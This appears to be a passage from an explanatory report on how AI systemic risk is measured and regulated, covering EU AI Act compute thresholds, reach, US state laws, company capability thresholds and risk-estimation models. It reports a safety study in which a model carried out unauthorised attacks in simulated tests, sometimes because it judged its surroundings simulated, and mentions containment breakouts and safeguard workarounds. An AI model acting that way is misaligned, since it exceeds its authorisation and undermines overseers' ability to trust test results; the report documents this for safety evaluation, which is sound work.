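The AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*), and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to assess and manage the model's risks. These rules have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

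A developer may contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer has to show, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no such risk. For a model below the limit, the Commission must instead find a reason to step in.

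The European Commission's *Recital 111*, a passage from the Act's preamble, explains the choice of compute. People may discover the full range of a model's abilities only after its release, and compute was one of the ways to approximate them when the law took effect. The recital defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises with every new generation of models, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 operations. Newer models have overtaken Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but it is still above the threshold because its training used 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

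The limit can also separate models with similar abilities. If Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 6.6 × 10^24 operations

The smaller model is about a third below the limit, so a regulator would presume that only the larger one poses a systemic risk. But the difference in size barely shows in their scores on GPQA, a science test, where the smaller model scored 46.7 and the larger one 51.1.

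The European count of training compute is broader than the one Heim and Koessler recommended, which covered only the main training run. According to the European Commission's text, it also includes compute used for fine-tuning, generating artificial training data and other work meant to improve the model before release. A developer that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run would have to count both.

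Even under the broader count, some shortcuts stay below the legal limit. Distilling from Llama 3.1 405B, as in the earlier example, would take about 8.6 × 10^23 operations in all, or 9 percent of the European limit.

### What can count below the limit

The Commission can also designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it has to consider:

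- **Parameters.** More parameters can make a model more capable, but Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter as many.
- **Training data.** The Commission can consider its quality as well as its size, for example in tokens. Quality could include whether the developer removed dangerous material, which a count of operations can't show.
- **Compute.** The Commission may use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training run if it doesn't have a count of operations.
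- **Types of input and output.** A model that reads and writes biological sequences may deserve attention at a smaller scale than one that only writes text.
- **Tested capability.** This includes how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it has access to.
- **Reach.** The law presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion.

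The annex doesn't specify how to weigh or combine these criteria. Even a model with 10,000 business users doesn't enter the category unless the Commission decides that it should. This flexibility lets the Commission act on a small but dangerous model, though it also makes the outcome harder for developers to predict.

The European Commission says in its published FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. This matters for agents, which have no category of their own in the Act. But designation applies to models, and most tools belong to the system around the model. If one company connects a model to a calendar and another connects the same model to a bank account, the Commission would have to decide whether to judge the model by the tools its developer supplies or by those that customers add. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

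The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out what a developer must document for companies that build on its model, and gives the context window as an example of the maximum size of inputs and outputs. A company that wants to analyse long contracts needs this figure to know whether they will fit. The number of parameters is in both Annex XII and Annex XIII's list of signs of systemic risk, but the context window is only in Annex XII. A large window could still matter indirectly if it helped a model do better on a test of long tasks.

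### How many people use a model

Apart from a model's abilities and tools, its reach also affects potential harm, because the same fault does more damage if more people encounter it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concentrates on bias, such as a chatbot that always argues for one side of a political question. If that chatbot changed the mind of one user in 1,000, it would change five minds with 5,000 users and 10,000 minds with 10 million.

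A model can cause harm through its reach even if it isn't especially capable and its users have no bad intentions. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They argue that harms from reach are probably less severe than those from the most advanced capabilities, but are almost certainly happening already.

Reach here means the number of people who interact with a model directly. It includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article written with one. If readers counted, almost everyone on the internet would be a user of every major model. Companies would report how many people sent each model more than a set number of requests in a month.

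Many people use a model through another company's product, which makes users harder to count. If a shop connects a chatbot to a model, the model's supplier may count one customer even if 50,000 shoppers use the chatbot. Under the proposal, the shop would report its 50,000 users, and adding the supplier's one customer would give a total of 50,001. The report describes such double counting as negligible. It rejects download figures because they don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because few people know which version they are using.

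Röttger and colleagues expect that companies would have to report once they had thousands of users, and that reach would become a relevant sign of systemic risk at millions of users. Nobody has the data to set these limits well, so they suggest collecting reports for several months first. They leave open whether the Act gives regulators the power to demand such reports.

A count of users also leaves out what they use the model for. A model that helps ten engineers run a power station has a tiny reach, as does one that a single person downloads to plan a crime. The report's definition excludes critical settings such as hospitals and infrastructure, so a regulator would need another way to assess them.

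### Whether to change the European limit

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the limit when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the limit to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

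*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the limit in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) had described an internal note that made a review of the compute limit a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The limit was still 10^25 in late November 2026. That month, the Commission's account of the second regular meeting of its scientific panel listed work on evaluations and several kinds of risk, but no revision of the limit.

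If the EU AI Act's training compute threshold were raised from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations, models such as Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. This would avoid some unnecessary examinations, but the Commission would have to find more of the models that do pose such risk by other means. No threshold can fix both problems, because models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in what they can do.

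The Joint Research Centre has published studies of several alternatives. In October 2025, the European Commission announced six reports by outside experts, including one each on compute thresholds, reach and how to identify high-impact capabilities. The experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines, but their proposals aren't binding.

Vanschoren's report in the same collection proposes combining a capability test with safety tests. A model would go on to more expensive tests for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control if it passed a set level of general capability or was meant for a high-risk use. This would avoid spending months examining every chatbot and would include some models that a compute limit misses. But the safety tests are still in development, and a model with middling general scores and one dangerous skill could avoid them unless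 its developer intended it for a high-risk use.

### Compute and revenue in American state laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That limit is ten times the European one, and Llama 3.1 405B falls below it. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law also covers developers who have started a training run and intend to exceed the limit, so some duties can begin before the model is finished.

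Developers above the compute limit have to publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they apply it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures for compute and revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also combines the two conditions.

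The revenue condition is meant to protect small companies from costs that a large one can easily bear. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and the price is falling. A start-up could raise that much from investors without having the staff to run a large compliance department. If the rules used compute alone, lawmakers would have to either burden such companies or raise the limit for everyone.

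Revenue measures a company's means and is only loosely related to danger. Suppose two developers train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations. One sells access and earns $2 billion a year, while the other relies on investors' money and gives its weights away. In California, only the first would have to publish a risk plan, although anyone could download the second model and remove its safeguards. Revenue may roughly track how many people use a model when the company charges them, but not when the model is free.

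### Capability thresholds in company policies

A company can run tests that a legislator can't, so its policy can refer to dangerous abilities directly. A capability threshold requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a company might promise to guard a model's weights more closely once the model can substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon.

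OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In general, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The definition includes tools because testers want to know what an attacker could do with a well-equipped model.

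Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the lower one for help with known weapons and the higher one for help with novel ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" in fields such as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model that reaches one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions.

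In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it treated the model as Critical in cybersecurity. Because the model had passed that threshold, OpenAI made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests and limited the strongest functions to a small group of testers. The model still has the ability, so these limits protect the public only as long as the refusals hold and nobody steals the weights.

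The same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its lower chemical and biological threshold but not the higher one. Such a judgement is more informative than a compute figure because it concerns a particular danger. It is also less exact than comparing 3.8 × 10^25 with a threshold of 10^25, because evaluators may disagree about whether a model gives "significant" help with a novel weapon.

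Careful experiments can't always show whether a model has passed a threshold. If a company had set its threshold at doubling beginners' success in the laboratory, the Active Site trial couldn't have shown whether the models it tested had passed, because its results were compatible with both no benefit and a doubling. The company would have to choose between applying the safeguards early, making the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users, and waiting for better evidence while people used the model.

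### Who should set and check the thresholds

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts from universities, governments, companies and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, University of Oxford, 2025). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, though many skipped questions.

| Statement | Average answer |
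|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Experts disagreed most about whether any thresholds should use training compute, but they widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 26 wanted compute thresholds only in combination with others, while three considered them sufficient. Fourteen suggested thresholds based on the setting a system works in or the number of people it reaches.

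People in private companies were less supportive of compute limits. When asked whether compute should be used to identify systems for further scrutiny, they averaged −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. One reason may be that companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, but their staff may also know more about how quickly methods change. Probably only a few people from private companies answered, because all five published averages for the group are multiples of one twelfth, as they would be with twelve respondents.

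Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking about thresholds may have encouraged participants to see them as desirable. The survey predates most of the evidence on agents, so it is better evidence of what experts wanted from thresholds than of which measure predicts harm.

Outsiders can verify a model's training compute more easily than its capability. To check whether a model meets a capability threshold, they need access to it and enough time and money to test it properly. They also need to know whether the company tested the model with its safeguards on or off.

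*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories argue that Europe's most demanding rules still depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check both compute figures and test results.

Regulators have also begun to ask about access that a system obtains for itself. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies must describe every case in which a model broke out of its containment, say whether the incident affected the EU, and explain what they have changed since.

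## What else must be known to estimate the danger of a particular system?

Two systems can match in context window, training compute, capability and access, and one can still be several times as likely to do harm. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated security tests at AISI, with and without a sentence in its instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The tools and scenarios were the same in both cases. The model took the most serious unauthorised action the researchers were looking for in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and 4 of 49 with it.

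Besides the four measures, an estimate of a system's danger depends on how the model tends to behave, which safeguards surround it, who uses it, how well potential victims can defend themselves, and what people could already do without it.

### How often a model oversteps

AISI designed the tests after the incidents of summer 2026 to measure how often models would overstep in similar conditions. Each model faced a hard cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. The instructions named the computers the model was allowed to attack. Other language models simulated the network and the people on it, so the tested model's actions could not affect anyone. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, ran each five times, and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block attacks.

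AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the model carried out the most serious action in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios.

The gap between Astra and Sol may reflect differences in skill as well as propensity. Models sometimes got stuck before the final stage until the run ended, so a less able model could score lower without being better behaved. Astra also remarked more often than the older models that its surroundings looked simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues can't say how much this raised its rate, but Astra also acted against targets it had earlier described as probably real.

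The software around the model may have contributed too. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to trouble, Astra asked the operator for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs. Each time, it got an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. If the software had waited for a person to answer, the same model might have taken fewer unauthorised actions.

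The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI gave them difficult or impossible tasks in a test informed by the Hugging Face breach. Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks.

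Both sets of results can be right, because they come from different situations. They may differ because OpenAI's training removed the kind of overstepping the company knew about and left other kinds in place. Either way, a model's rate of misbehaviour varies with the situation, so the most useful rate for an operator comes from tests that resemble the operator's own tasks, instructions and software.

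### Safeguards, and who can remove them

OpenAI explains that safeguards for a model like Astra have to prevent harm both from malicious users and from the model acting without authorisation. Training the model to refuse harmful requests mainly helps with malicious users. Monitoring and isolation can help prevent unauthorised actions, even when no user has asked for anything harmful.

The strength of safeguards varies between companies and over time. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work would probably deter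 a casual user but not an organised criminal group, which could also share the method with people unable to find it themselves.

The same model can also respond differently to different users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with an ordinary account may therefore see more of the model's abilities than a flagged user.

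Most of this protection disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so a downloaded copy works without them. Users can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer can't see what they do, close their accounts or recall the copies. (The same freedom lets a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and lets outside researchers study how it works.)

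Filtering the training data gave downloadable language models some protection, but that protection may not last in other kinds of model. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering was effective in downloadable models of proteins, but that its effect might not survive further training.

Safeguards on a closed model may protect the public only until a downloadable model matches its abilities. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap held for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, a model with similar cyber abilities would become available for anyone to download sometime between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from weaker models, and the gap could widen again.

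### How well the target is defended

A model that can break only into badly defended networks mainly endangers the people who run those networks. The simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview completed in spring 2026 was small and weakly defended. AISI has since built a harder one, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, so by itself it would have been of little use to someone attacking a network like this one.

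The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons, and that a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A company would have had most of a day to notice the intruder if it had security staff on duty at night, but otherwise might have found out the next morning.

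Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The same model could therefore be more dangerous to a small manufacturer than to a well-staffed bank.

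### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that nobody can determine whether a model is safe by examining it alone. One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text can be identical to an ordinary office email. The attachment and the sender's purpose make it fraud, and the model has no access to either. It could therefore avoid helping fraudsters only by refusing to write ordinary emails too, which would make it useless for office work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming mail.

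One counterargument is that some capabilities are dangerous in almost any setting. OpenAI says that Astra found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and combined them to take full control of a computer from an ordinary account. If a company offered that ability without restrictions to 100 million people and one in a million wanted to use it for crime, 100 criminals would have it. Defenders couldn't repair every computer before the first of those criminals tried an attack.

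This limits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument without refuting it. Even Astra's skill at finding flaws can help a company repair its own software, so its effect still depends on who has it and who finds the flaws first. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for harms like phishing, where a single success does limited damage and outside defences already exist, but less well where one success could be a disaster or the defences don't exist yet. In those cases a developer has good reason to restrict the model itself, even though some legitimate users will lose out.

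### What a model adds to existing danger

Criminals broke into companies long before language models existed, so not all the harm done with a model is harm that the model caused. Researchers call the difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

Suppose criminals would commit 1,000 frauds a year without AI and 1,100 with a certain model. The model's marginal risk is 100 frauds a year, even if they used it in all 1,100.

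The answer depends on what the second term includes. If a free model had already raised the number of frauds from 1,000 to 1,090, a new model that raised it to 1,100 would add only 10, and its developer could truthfully say that the release made little difference. But if ten successive releases each added 7 percent, the number of frauds would almost double. Comparing a model with its latest rivals helps a company decide about one release, but a government needs a comparison with a world without AI to see the total effect of AI.

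That second baseline is hard to establish, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated it mostly from figures for the previous two or three years, before many attackers used AI.

### Scoring the risks of an agent

Organisations need some way to combine all these factors. The simplest is a scored checklist, such as the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework by Khoo and colleagues, whose classification of agents' actions appeared earlier. A company using it works through these steps:

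1. It lists the parts of the agent, the way they fit together, and the actions that the agent can take.
2. For each item, it asks what could go wrong. The agent might fail by itself, an outsider might manipulate it, or a tool might break.
3. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood, taking into account what the agent is for and how sensitive its data is.
4. It keeps the risks that reach its minimum score for both, and adds safeguards against them.
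5. It judges whether the risk that remains is acceptable.

Khoo and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical agent that searches the web and writes research reports. They start with 38 possible risks. One of them, hostile instructions on a web page, scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, above the company's minimums of 3 and 4. Ten risks pass in all, and they require 17 safeguards. For a second hypothetical agent, which writes and runs software, 25 of 48 risks pass. More pass partly because this agent has wider powers and partly because its company is more cautious and set a lower minimum for likelihood.

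The method is quick, and it makes a company consider access and setting as well as the model. But because a risk must meet minimum scores for both impact and likelihood, a catastrophe that scores 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood would drop off the research agent's list, while a moderate nuisance that happened often would stay. The scores also aren't quantities, so a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. The framework is better suited to an office deciding how to set up an agent than to a government worried about rare disasters. Khoo and colleagues leave testing it against real results to future work.

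### From test scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, try to estimate harm in dollars instead. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, each with the same four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

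An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each one. As in the earlier example of a 20-step task, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

No test measures these chances directly, so the researchers ask experts to estimate them from test results. As *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes, an expert looks at a task from a cybersecurity test and estimates how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if they had a model able to solve that task. In an example from SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an expert who learns that a model can solve a certain task raises their estimate of the chance that attackers succeed in creating malicious software by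 5 percent.

For the full study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on one scenario, in which a criminal group locks a small company's files and demands a ransom. Each expert made up to 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of test difficulty, and gave a lowest and highest plausible value for each. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

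The estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of late 2025. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario. In the ransom scenarios, AI increased successful attacks on small companies much more than on large ones. A capability score doesn't measure two of the factors, the number of attackers and the damage each successful attack does, so estimating them requires a separate judgement.

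These estimates are very uncertain. In the ransom scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The humans disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more as the test tasks got harder. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI. In two scenarios AI appeared to reduce the danger, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had. They had no suitable test of skill at deceiving people, so they used hacking tests even for steps that depend on deception. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

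Estimates of biological risk have even less evidence behind them. Experts on cyberattacks have decades of incident records, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biological attacks have no comparable record, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on such methods, still lists checking and updating the estimates as open questions.

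Putting numbers on each factor is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Two experts may both call a model "high risk", one because they expect many more attackers and the other because they expect each attack to succeed more often. They would then recommend different defences.

### Four invented systems

An example with invented systems and numbers shows how these factors work together. Reader is a weak model with a huge context window and no tools. Adviser is a heavily trained model that people can use only through chat. Clerk is a small but capable model that runs code and uses its owner's accounts without supervision. Flagship is a leading model with internet access, and a person approves its actions there.

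| System | Context window (tokens) | Training compute (operations) | Score on a hacking test | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 2,000,000 (first) | 8 × 10^24 (third) | 10 percent (fourth) | None (joint third) |
| Adviser | 400,000 (third) | 5 × 10^26 (first) | 70 percent (second) | None (joint third) |
| Clerk | 128,000 (fourth) | 3 × 10^24 (fourth) | 60 percent (third) | Code and accounts, unsupervised (first) |
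| Flagship | 1,000,000 (second) | 3 × 10^26 (second) | 90 percent (first) | Internet, supervised (second) |

Each measure puts a different system first. To see which system is the most dangerous, we have to choose a harm. Take the theft of customer records from small companies by criminals who try to use the system:

extra thefts per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × (chance of success with the system − chance without it)

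Criminals blocked by the safeguards carry on without the system, so they add nothing to the total. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with each system and would succeed 2 percent of the time without it.

| System | Share past the safeguards | Chance of success with the system | Extra thefts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 80 percent | 2.5 percent | 4 |
| Adviser | 20 percent | 5 percent | 6 |
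| Clerk | 50 percent | 12 percent | 50 |
| Flagship | 2 percent | 42 percent | 8 |

Clerk does the most harm, although it has the smallest context window and the least training compute. This result follows from the invented inputs and proves nothing about real systems. It is more informative to change one input at a time and see how each change affects the number of extra thefts.

| Change | Reader | Adviser | Clerk | Flagship |
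|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Twice as many attempts | 8 | 12 | 100 | 16 |
| Twice the chance of success with the system | 24 | 16 | 110 | 16 |
| No safeguards | 5 | 30 | 100 | 400 |
| Better defences halve the chance of success, with or without the system | 2 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| A free model already gives everyone a 5 percent chance | 0 | 0 | 35 | 7 |

Safeguards matter most for Flagship. If someone stole its weights, or its developer published them, the extra thefts would rise from 8 to 400, making it by far the most dangerous of the four. Removing Reader's safeguards would matter little, because they stop few people and the model offers little help. Reader's estimate depends most on the chance of success, which is so close to the baseline that doubling it would multiply the extra thefts by six. A free rival would reduce the marginal risk of Reader and Adviser to zero.

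The four measures affect this estimate mainly through the chance of success with the system. A larger context window for Clerk would not change the estimate unless it helped criminals succeed. New tools could change it a lot. If Adviser could run code and its users' chance of success rose from 5 to 30 percent, it would cause 56 extra thefts, more than Clerk, with the same weights and training compute as before.

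The formula covers only misuse, not harm a system might cause without a criminal's help. Suppose Clerk carries out 100,000 ordinary tasks a year, oversteps its instructions in one of every 10,000, and exposes customer records in a fifth of those cases. That adds two exposures a year. If a company lets only trusted staff use Clerk, these exposures could be the greater danger, and Clerk's propensity to overstep would then matter more than any safeguard against misuse.

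Real inputs would be much less certain than these. If the number of attempts, the share that get past the safeguards and the added chance of success could each be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be 27 times too high or too low. Clerk's estimate is only about six times Flagship's, so it would be unclear which system was more dangerous. Flagship's developer could reduce that doubt most by paying skilled testers to attack its safeguards, because if 20 percent of attempts got past them instead of 2 percent, Flagship's estimate would rise to 80 extra thefts, more than Clerk's.
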